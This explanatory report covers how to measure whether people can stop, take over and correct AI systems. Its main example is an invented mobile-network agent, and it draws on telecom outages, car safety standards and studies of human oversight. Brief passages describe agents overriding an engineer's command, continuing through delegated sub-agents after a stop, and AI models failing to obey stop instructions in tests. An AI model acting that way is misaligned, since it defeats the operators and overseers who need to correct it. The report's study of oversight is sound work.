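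TS 25058 gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary between systems. Stakeholders may also choose a subset of the four checks. Two software firms could therefore both follow the guidance even if one tests only whether its agent obeys and the other also tests how fast it obeys and under which faults.

The planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is to contain a set of quality measures. In mid-2026 it was a newly registered project with a working-group draft but no committee draft. It will depend on the AI quality model, which is under revision.

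A separate draft, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, covers simulation and formal methods. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system can't behave in certain ways. Such a proof probably isn't feasible for the agent's forecasting model, but it might be for the small program that passes a wake command to a cell. For now, the mobile company has to define its own measures.

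### Candidate measures for the cell-switching agent

The concepts in TS 8200 suggest five measures. The results in this table are invented:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Starting states from which a command leads to a safe state ÷ starting states tested | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Time to effect | Time from the command until the target state is stable, at the 95th percentile | 40 minutes |
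| Transfer success | Transfers after which only the new controller has the control points ÷ transfers attempted | 47 ÷ 50 = 94% |
| Transfer cost | Operations and working time per transfer | 4 operations, 1 minute |
| Side effects | Unwanted changes per 100 commands | 6 dropped calls |

Reachability depends heavily on how the company weights the states. Suppose its engineers test the wake command on a cell in four states:

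| State of the cell | Share of the night | Share of cases where an engineer needs to intervene | Coverage after the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, with a switch-off planned | 25% | 10% | Yes |
| Asleep, link working | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| Waking | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| Asleep, link broken | 1% | 20% | No |

Reachability is 75% if every state counts equally, 99% if states are weighted by time, and 80% if they are weighted by the need to intervene. The software firm would probably advertise the 99% figure. The 80% figure is a better measure of the risk to the valley, because a broken link makes intervention more necessary and also prevents it. The company can estimate the weights only after months of use, and none of the three figures covers states that nobody has identified.

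Averages can hide slow responses. If 90 of 100 wake commands take 6 minutes and the other 10 take 40, the mean is 9.4 minutes. The agent would meet a 10-minute target on average, although one command in ten misses it by half an hour. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of commands take effect, is 40 minutes, well over the target. A command that never takes effect has no response time, so the tester has to count it as a missed deadline instead of leaving it out.

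The company also has to decide when to stop timing. A cell's own report that it is on is weak evidence of coverage, and a test call from the village is better. The coverage should also last. ISO/IEC define stability as the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a specified period. The company could require thirty minutes of coverage, so that a cell that turns on and fails again two minutes later does not count as a success.

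The three failed transfers in the example differ in seriousness. In two of them, the console showed that the engineer had control, but the agent sent another switch-off command. In the third, the agent released the cell and the console froze, so neither the agent nor the engineer could wake the cell. All three lower the success rate equally, so the company should describe each failure as well as count it.

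A transfer of control that takes little effort for one cell can take hours when an engineer has to intervene on a large scale. If each cell requires four operations and a minute of work, taking over 300 cells from a console with no group command requires 1,200 operations and five hours. The test should therefore include the largest intervention that an engineer may need.

To measure the side effects of commands, the company should compare them with similar nights without commands. When a cell wakes, its neighbours adjust their power, and some calls at the edge of their range may drop. If six calls drop per 100 commands, but two would have dropped anyway, the commands caused about four. The company should count these dropped calls separately from the extra electricity, because it can't restore them.

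### How many faultless tests are enough

An agent that stops every time an engineer sends a stop command, 60 times in a row, may still have an unreliable stop function. A function that fails on average once in 50 attempts would have a 30% chance of passing all 60 tests.

If p is the true failure rate and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%. For 60 tests:

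(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Sixty tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. For larger numbers of failure-free tests, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tests.

| Faultless tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the company's engineers send 500 such commands a year, a failure rate of 5% means 25 failures and a rate of 1% means five.

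One failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound to about 7.7%, and with one failure, showing a failure rate below 1% would take 473 tests instead of 299. If the software firm repairs the fault, it should restart the count rather than ignore the failure and continue, because the repaired agent is a different system and the repair could have introduced a new fault.

Good systems often fail such tests too. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. A firm that can choose the number of tests will therefore prefer a short series, so the buyer or the regulator has good reason to set the number in advance.

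The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Waking 300 cells in one night may produce 300 successes, but these tests are not independent because all the cells run the same software. If a security certificate expires the next morning, all 300 will reject the engineer's command. Tests on 300 calm nights also provide very little evidence about whether the command would work during a storm.

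### Controllability in cars

The car industry has measured controllability the longest, although it uses the word to mean people's ability to avoid harm. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026), ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability in terms of the driver's timely reactions. If the brakes fail and the driver steers safely onto an empty field, the situation was controllable in this sense, even though the driver couldn't control the brakes.

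ISO 26262 has four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises. The worst combination leads to the strictest safety requirements, ASIL D (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018). If the other two ratings stay at their worst, a move from C3 to C2 lowers the requirements by one level. Lower requirements save the carmaker money, so it has an incentive to rate drivers' ability to control the situation generously. The mobile company could similarly require the agent to be more reliable where a switch-off is harder for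 an engineer to correct.

Under a European code of practice for driver assistance systems, a fault can be rated C2 if at least 20 drivers face it without knowing it is coming and all of them control the situation. By the same calculation as for the stop tests, 20 successes show with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers can cope. Showing the 90% in the definition of C2 would take 29 drivers, but the code accepts 20. C1 would take 299 drivers without a failure. According to the code, this is too much effort, and carmakers commonly rely on expert judgement instead.

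Studies of take-over time, the time drivers need to resume control from an automated car, come closer to measuring control transfer in the ISO/IEC sense. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people in a simulator take over at motorway speed without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly with a phone or tablet in their hands.

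A fast take-over can still be a poor one. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle, and found that drivers with less time reacted sooner but worse. The mobile company should record both the speed of a transfer and what happens afterwards, since an engineer who takes over 300 cells in a hurry may wake the wrong ones.

More recent research also covers failures without a warning and drivers' own sense of control. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested interfaces for such failures with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with different ways of sharing control, and compared their driving data with their ratings of the interaction. The same comparison would be useful for the night shift, because a well-designed console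 could make engineers feel in control of an agent that ignores some of their commands.

Neither study was designed to assign a controllability class, and samples of this size could rarely support one. Even if all 48 drivers had coped with a fault, this would show only that at least 94% of similar drivers can, and it would show nothing about drivers aged seventy. A figure of 94% is enough for C2 but not for C1.

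The controllability classes are of little help when nobody is driving. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* generally puts highly automated vehicles in C3, since the person on board may be blind or have no driving licence. Shinde and colleagues therefore propose to measure "transferability", the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback system that brings it to a safe condition before a fault causes harm. For each test, they record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the safe condition, and where it stopped. They then assign a class from T0 (best) to T3 (worst) based on the lower confidence bound of the success rate.

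Shinde and colleagues also compare the class a system is designed for with the class that the evidence supports in particular conditions. A truck with duplicate brakes and steering might be designed for T0 but achieve only T2 where the hard shoulder is blocked. A gap of two classes makes the design claim invalid in those conditions. The cell-switching agent could similarly achieve its intended class on a calm night but fall two classes short in a storm. The classes are only ranks, so a gap of two is not necessarily twice as bad as a gap of one. The thresholds still have to be set for each type of vehicle and situation. Three of the six co-authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. The proposal is not part of ISO 26262.

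### The Rogers outage

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, a large Canadian telephone and internet company, deleted a filter from a router while tidying up its configuration during an upgrade. Without the filter, routing information flooded the network's core routers, which had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the last regions recovered about 26 hours later. Xona Partners' official review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), explains why the repair took so long.

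Rogers had a management network that let its engineers reach the routers remotely, but it depended on the core that had just failed. The company's operations centre had no backup connection from another provider, so Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff also struggled to talk to each other because most of them used Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home. Almost five hours after the outage began, the company was sending competitors' SIM cards to remote sites.

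Without access to the routers, the engineers couldn't read the error logs. They had also made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse. They first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, and took about 14 hours to trace the cause to the routers that were flooding them.

TS 8200 describes a system as being in an "out of control state" when it is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. The Rogers network was in that state for remote engineers, although someone standing next to a router could still work on it. A test of remote commands would probably have succeeded on an ordinary day, and only a test with the core switched off would have revealed the problem.

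The company's assessment of the risk had a similar weakness. The change that caused the failure was in the sixth of seven phases. Rogers first rated the upgrade high-risk, but after five phases without trouble its algorithm lowered the rating to "low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory. Five successes are weak evidence even for a repeated action, since they leave a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, and the sixth action was different from the first five.

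Emergency calls show why the end point of a measurement matters. While Rogers' core network was down, its radio cells stayed on, so many phones remained attached to Rogers instead of switching to a competitor's network for 9-1-1 calls. A count of active cells would have been high even though callers couldn't get help. The recovery could also have overloaded the network again if millions of phones had registered at once, so Rogers let them back gradually.

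Rogers has since built a separate management network and added connections from other providers. In July 2024 the regulator wrote that the measures had addressed the cause and that Rogers had confirmed completing them all (CRTC, *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024). Xona Partners advise network companies to practise handling outages and to use automatic rollback, which restores the old configuration if an engineer loses access before confirming a change. They are not sure that rollback would have prevented this outage.

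The mobile company could apply the same lessons to its agent. The wake command should reach a cell by a route that works even when the main network is down, and engineers should regularly test the command with the main route cut.

### Why test results may not hold in use

Test results from before an update to the agent may not apply afterwards. If the company tests the wake command on one random cell each night, it needs 299 nights without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. If the software firm updates the agent every month, each version gets only about 30 tests, which can at best show a rate below 9.5%. Testing ten cells a night would give about 300 tests a month. Fewer tests are needed if the wake command is kept in a separate program that doesn't change when the model does, because its earlier results remain valid. Some AI models have failed to comply with stop instructions in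 tests, so a stop function should cut off the model's access to the cells instead of relying on the model to comply.

The surroundings also change. A new campsite can fill an empty valley with phones, and a neighbouring company can shut down a mast that used to carry emergency calls. Safety researchers at the University of York list related difficulties for automated driving. Testers have to control all the relevant conditions and argue that they have covered enough of them. When a failure occurs on the road, they may be unable to reproduce it in the laboratory or even find out what state the system was in. A log of each cell's power, link and traffic at the time of every command would make the agent's failures easier to reproduce and investigate.

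Control loops that work well separately can interfere with each other. Suppose an engineer wakes a cell at the edge of the town. A separate load-balancing program moves the phones there to a stronger neighbouring cell. The agent then switches off the empty cell, the neighbour becomes overloaded, and the agent wakes the cell again. If each round takes ten minutes and waking takes six of them, the cell carries traffic for only four. Both programs work as designed and may have passed their own tests. A network with twelve such programs has 66 pairs to test, and some problems arise only when three programs interact.

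Delegation can make a stop command appear to take effect sooner than it does. The agent may stop within a second of the command, while a switching agent to which it has passed a list of forty cells continues working through them at one every fifteen seconds for another ten minutes. A test of only the first agent would record a stopping time of one second. The company should measure the time until the last action by any agent working on the task, which requires the first agent to keep a record of what it has delegated.

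Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. If the agent is installing new software on the valley's cell and an engineer stops it halfway, the cell may be unable to start until a technician drives there. Even though the stop command worked quickly, letting the installation finish would have been better. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that a system either performs or doesn't perform at all. The designers could make the installation atomic by keeping the old software until the new version has started correctly. The company should test this on a spare cell in a laboratory, because a failed test in the valley would cause an outage there.

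## Measuring intervenability in systems in use

In the AI quality sense, intervenability concerns what the operator can do to prevent harm. For the cell-switching agent, the operator is a whole company, with engineers, alarms and a call centre. Even a wake command that works in every test prevents harm only if someone sends it. If the console makes dangerous outages hard to spot, the company can't reliably prevent harm with it, however alert its engineers are. That is a flaw in the system, even if a sleepy engineer is arguably just a staffing problem. A useful measurement therefore covers the whole process from the start of the danger to the return of coverage.

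### From danger to restored coverage

For an intervention to succeed, an engineer has to notice the outage, judge correctly that it is dangerous and send the right command in time. The command then has to take effect. Suppose the company examines 1,000 cases in which its agent switched off a village's last cell:

| Step | Chance of success | Cases still on track | Overall success if this step never failed |
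|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.70 | 700 | 71% |
| Judge correctly | 0.90 | 630 | 55% |
| Act in time | 0.80 | 504 | 62% |
| Command takes effect | 0.99 | 499 | 50% |

Each chance is conditional, which means that it applies only to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.90, for example, is the share of correct judgements among the 700 outages that engineers noticed. The overall chance is the product:

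0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50

The company restores coverage in time in only half the cases, although no single step fails that often. Adding one percentage point to a step's chance of success raises the total by the product of the other three chances, so a point added to the weakest step helps most. Raising the chance of noticing by ten points increases the total from 50% to 57%. Perfecting the wake command, which is the easiest part to test, adds only half a point.

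Changing one step can also affect the others. A more sensitive alarm might raise noticing to 0.90 but produce so many false alarms that correct judgement falls to 0.65. The total would drop to 46%. An alarm that comes ten minutes earlier, with no other change, could raise noticing to 0.80 and timely action to 0.90, for a total of 64%. The company therefore has to measure the whole chain again after each change.

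The last step depends on more than working hardware. In Liu and Xu's example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change the result and then use the changed result. Similarly, if the agent overrides the engineer's command a minute later, the command has not taken effect in any useful sense.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

A failure at the Australian phone company Optus in September 2025 shows how long the early steps can take. The system was an ordinary phone network, but its operator had to go through the same steps.

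While preparing to upgrade a firewall, engineers from Nokia, an Optus contractor, closed a gateway without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls soon went through another route, but most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 150 connected, according to an account on TelSoc of the independent review Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. RNZ (2025) reports two deaths linked to the outage.

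Optus gave a timeline to the Australian Senate, which Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* summarises:

| Time on 18 September | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 12:17 a.m. | Nokia begins closing the gateway | 0 |
| Within half an hour | Both companies open tickets about failing calls | Up to 30 minutes |
| 10:13 a.m. | Customers start reporting that they can't reach Triple Zero | 9 h 56 min |
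| 1:15 p.m. | The South Australian ambulance service warns Optus | 12 h 58 min |
| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident | 13 h 34 min |
| 2:23 p.m. | Nokia starts to reverse the change | 14 h 6 min |
| 2:31 p.m. | The gateway is open again | 14 h 14 min |

The reversal took eight minutes, about 1% of the total, so a test of the command alone would have given an excellent result. Almost 13 hours passed before the ambulance service's warning. The review puts that warning sixteen minutes later than the Optus timeline does.

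Engineers noticed signs of a problem within half an hour but misjudged them. Nokia took its alert for a side effect of the planned work. Optus asked whether the failures were related to the firewall, but nobody investigated further. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in the affected states. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls nationwide, also saw nothing unusual in its own data, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. At least five customers correctly described the problem to the Optus call centre, but its staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on.

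Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises this as hindsight bias. Alerts during planned work are often ambiguous, and only someone who knows the outcome can easily pick out the one that mattered. The engineer who did the work also followed the procedure that colleagues had selected and three reviewers had checked.

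The criticism is fair to the individuals, but it makes the company's arrangements look worse. If only one alert in 200 during planned work signals a real fault, staff who dismiss every alert will usually be right but will eventually miss a fault that leads to disaster. An alert that reported a collapse in emergency calls from South Australia would have needed much less interpretation. Before the outage, the company could have tested how its staff handled ambiguous alerts.

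There was also an automatic backup that didn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. A phone that can't reach its own network should place an emergency call through another one, but only 66 calls got through that way. The review suspects a timer that limited how long a phone kept trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 to fix an earlier problem with emergency calls from certain Google phones. This change was one of two interventions that were meant to prevent harm but probably contributed to it. The other was an engineer's decision to isolate the firewall as a precaution, which six earlier upgrades of the same kind had not required.

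In July 2026, the regulator took Optus Mobile to court, alleging that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions during the outage (ACMA, 2026).

### Why counting interventions doesn't work

A count of how often engineers intervene leaves out the dangerous switch-offs they miss, though it would be much simpler to collect. Suppose one company's agent makes four dangerous switch-offs a year and its engineers catch two, while another company's agent makes 40 and its engineers also catch two. Both companies report two interventions, but the first has two uncorrected outages and the second has 38.

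The count therefore depends on both how well the agent performs and how the engineers behave. An inattentive night shift can lower it, and nervous engineers who wake cells for no reason can raise it. To interpret the count, the company also needs to know how many interventions were necessary. For this agent, a program can search the logs for every occasion on which a village lost its last cell, whether or not an engineer reacted. For an agent that writes legal advice, somebody would have to read the advice to judge whether an intervention was necessary.

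Averted harm is harder to count because it never happens. When an engineer wakes the valley's cell, nobody learns whether a resident would have needed it. If one such outage in 200 coincides with an emergency call, 200 successful interventions avert one blocked call on average, and the company can't tell which intervention averted it. Leaving some outages uncorrected for comparison would show how much harm the interventions avert, but would put residents at unacceptable risk. The company can instead measure the hazard, in minutes without coverage per village.

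Even harm that happens can go unrecorded. Optus first believed the outage had blocked 10 calls. By the evening it had identified 100 affected customers, the next day it was checking on 524 more, and it later revised the total to 455. Nokia's data had shown no failures, because the blocked calls never reached the part of the network that kept the records.

Serious cases are also rare. With four dangerous switch-offs a year, the company would have 40 cases after ten years. If its engineers caught 20 of them, the 95% margin of error would still be about 15 percentage points either way. With monthly updates, the agent would have changed 120 times by then.

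### Planted faults, drills and near misses

Since real cases are too few, the company has to create some or get more information from those it has:

| Method | What it tests best | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Noticing and judging | Attention that real faults may need | Engineers may take a real alarm for a test |
| Drills | Acting together, and whether commands take effect | Staff time and possible disruption | People who expect a drill are more alert |
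| Review of near misses | Judgement and timing in real conditions | Analysts' time | Staff may not report their mistakes |

Airport security has used planted faults for years. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. The mobile company could similarly show a false outage on the console and send the engineer's wake command to a simulation. The test should end immediately if a real alarm arrives.

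Planting faults makes faults more common, which affects how well people find them. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reports that people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A company that plants twenty faults a month may therefore overestimate how many real faults its engineers would catch without the planted ones. If it keeps planting faults permanently, the higher rate may be accurate, and the tests could help engineers catch real faults as well as measure how many they catch.

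Drills can include people, such as call centre staff, whom a fault planted on one console would not reach. The Optus review recommended drills. Australia's Triple Zero Custodian, which oversees the emergency call service, lists an exercise called "Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect" on 20 October 2025. The communications department, DITRDCSA, also expected a code that would require the three mobile network companies to test emergency calls from end to end every six months. Such a test can find phones that fail to switch networks, but it is unlikely to fall during a 14-hour outage.

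An automatic test call every five minutes would quickly find a fault that blocks emergency calls. But that makes 288 calls a day per region, or 2,304 for Australia's eight states and main territories, and the people who answer emergency calls can't take them all. The tests could go to a separate number, but they might then take a different route and succeed while real emergency calls fail. Ordinary calls at Optus went through in this way while emergency calls failed. Customers who test their phones by calling Triple Zero also add to the operators' load, though on a smaller scale. The review encouraged these tests even though the rules require phone companies to minimise non-emergency calls to Triple Zero.

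Near-miss reviews use real events, such as a village losing coverage for ten minutes when nobody needed help, and they depend on honest reports. In aviation, a NASA reporting system encourages such reports by generally protecting pilots from penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. After the outage, by contrast, Optus's chairman announced financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. These penalties may satisfy a demand for accountability for harm, but an engineer who expects dismissal has good reason to keep quiet about the next mistake. A company could reserve its penalties for people who conceal a near miss.

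### How people supervise AI agents in use

The developers of AI agents have the most data on real interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users approve each action by default, but they can let the agent act without asking. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

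| Users | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions |
| About 750 sessions | Full automatic approval | Over 40% of sessions |
| About 10 sessions | Interruption | 5% of turns |
| More experienced | Interruption | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic interpret this as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer checking every step but intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledge, and people who disliked the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Above all, nobody knows how many turns *needed* an interruption. Experienced users may have caught every problem if 9 turns in 100 needed one, but they missed at least 21 if 30 did.

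Many interruptions also have little to do with harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

Intervention counts are more informative when reported with task outcomes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users' inattention alone is unlikely to explain both changes. However, a successful programming session can still cause harm, and Claude itself classified which sessions had succeeded.

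Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People have to intervene before such actions happen, just as they have to intervene before an emergency call is dropped.

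Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. The company sells agents and benefits from this conclusion, but others share the concern. The programmer Simon Willison considers "confirmation fatigue" real and prefers a mode in which software does most of the checking. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if the other 7% were bad. Evaluators could test for carelessness by planting bad requests and measuring how often users approve them.

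Nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result before anyone relies on it. The mobile company has no chance to do this when the agent switches off a cell. It could follow Anthropic's advice for cells in the city and still require approval before the agent switches off the last cell in a village.

Users can only interrupt an agent if it has a way to stop. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found a pause or stop function in 20. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole installation. With such a platform, the mobile company would have to give up all the night's savings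 to correct one cell.

Twelve of the 30 products either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Users who can't tell when to stop an agent get little use from a stop button. In five products, users could not easily intervene once the agent had started.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any of these functions, so a documented button may not work, and a product may have one that its documentation omits. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments. The information dates from the end of 2025, so some products have probably changed since. The AI Agent Index website still presented this edition as the latest in mid-2026. The gap extends beyond office software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found inadequate human oversight of agents in all four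 fields it surveyed, including communication networks.

### Experiments with human overseers

Experimenters know which outputs are wrong because they inserted the errors themselves. They can therefore measure what is unclear from usage data, especially whether people judge the outputs correctly.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. A console that makes engineers write a justification for each override could likewise discourage them from overriding, even though the justifications would improve the log and therefore accountability in the sense of traceability.

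Training does not remove automation bias. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with recommendations from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained in AI. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for those who received only correct recommendations. Some of this gap may come from correct advice helping the second group, and the study had no group working without the model to measure that effect.

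Other errors are visible only across many cases. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions and found that they followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as a fair one. An engineer could approve every switch-off in a rural area for a sensible reason and never notice that the same three valleys always lose coverage. Someone has to review the decisions over weeks to find such a pattern.

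Working with AI may also weaken the knowledge that people need to oversee it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, and those without one scored 67%. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors. This was one short learning task, so it doesn't show how an experienced engineer's knowledge changes over years of working with AI.

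Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker explain such results with signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2025). The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can distinguish bad outputs from good ones, from *response bias*, how readily the person calls an output bad. Under the usual assumptions, sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

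The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the person flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 switch-offs are dangerous. One engineer flags 63% of the dangerous ones, as in the chain above, and 5% of the harmless ones. Another flags 90% of the dangerous ones and about 24% of the harmless ones. Both have a d′ of 1.98, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart. The second engineer is just more suspicious, and so catches 27 more dangerous switch-offs but also makes roughly 1,900 more needless interventions.

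The extra needless wake commands may be acceptable. Each wastes only electricity and a minute of work, which adds up to about 32 hours over the whole period. But the higher hit rate alone doesn't show that the engineers' judgement has improved. Telling engineers to be more careful mainly changes their response bias, while a console that shows which villages depend on a single cell could improve their sensitivity. A test needs both harmless cases and planted faults to distinguish these two effects.

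Langer and colleagues offer a framework rather than new measurements. The experiments contain far more errors per hour than a normal night shift. Wolfe's team found that people miss targets more often when they are rare, so engineers may do worse in practice than the participants did.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Doubts about human oversight predate these experiments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifts the blame from agencies and developers to the employee using the algorithm. Green proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit the justification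 and evidence to democratic review.

Later rules address part of the first objection. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, and the draft European standard on oversight includes testing for it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the person has the power to change the outcome, adequate access to information, self-control and the right intentions. A company can check these conditions. Much of the evidence Green cites also concerns people who correct individual predictions. Noticing that a whole village has lost coverage is easier, at least with a good alarm.

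Catching half the dangerous outages is better than catching none only if oversight doesn't change what the company deploys. Without a night shift, the company might bar the agent from villages with a single cell and have ten dangerous outages a year. If a night shift reassured the company enough to let the agent work everywhere, it might have forty and catch twenty. Residents would then suffer twice as many uncorrected outages because of the oversight. Green's second objection is therefore the harder one to answer, and his demand for evidence before deployment remains sound. For the cell-switching agent, the company would get that evidence by measuring the chain of four chances before it removes any other safeguard.

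### Testing privacy requests

Outsiders can measure intervenability in the privacy sense, because anyone whose data a company holds may send it a request. *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), by Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann, reports on three rounds of requests for personal data sent to the vendors of 225 apps between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or never replied, and 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The fulfilment rate fell between the start of GDPR enforcement in 2018 and the last round.

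Official surveys suggest better compliance. The European Data Protection Board reports that in 2024, data protection authorities across Europe questioned 1,185 organisations about access requests, and two thirds of the authorities rated compliance average to high. The two results aren't directly comparable because the organisations and years differ. But a questionnaire mostly collects descriptions of safeguards, so a real request is a better test of whether they work.

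A prompt answer to a data request can be a failure if it sends the data to the wrong person. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr described how Pavur requested Knerr's data from more than 150 organisations, with her consent but without proper proof of identity. About a quarter of those that held data on her released it after weak checks. If the mobile company rewards its staff only for speed, it may send a resident's location history to a stalker.

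Erasure requires a second test, because a company's confirmation is only its own report. For *Leave No Data Behind* (2022), Eduard Rupp, Emmanuel Syrmoudis and Jens Grossklags asked 90 online services to erase personal data, then sent access requests to find out what was left. The mobile company could commission a similar test with volunteers who object to the agent's use of their location. If the company answers 80 of 100 objections within the legal month, but the agent still uses the location data of 20 of those 80 people, the success rate is 60%, since late and missing answers also count as failures.
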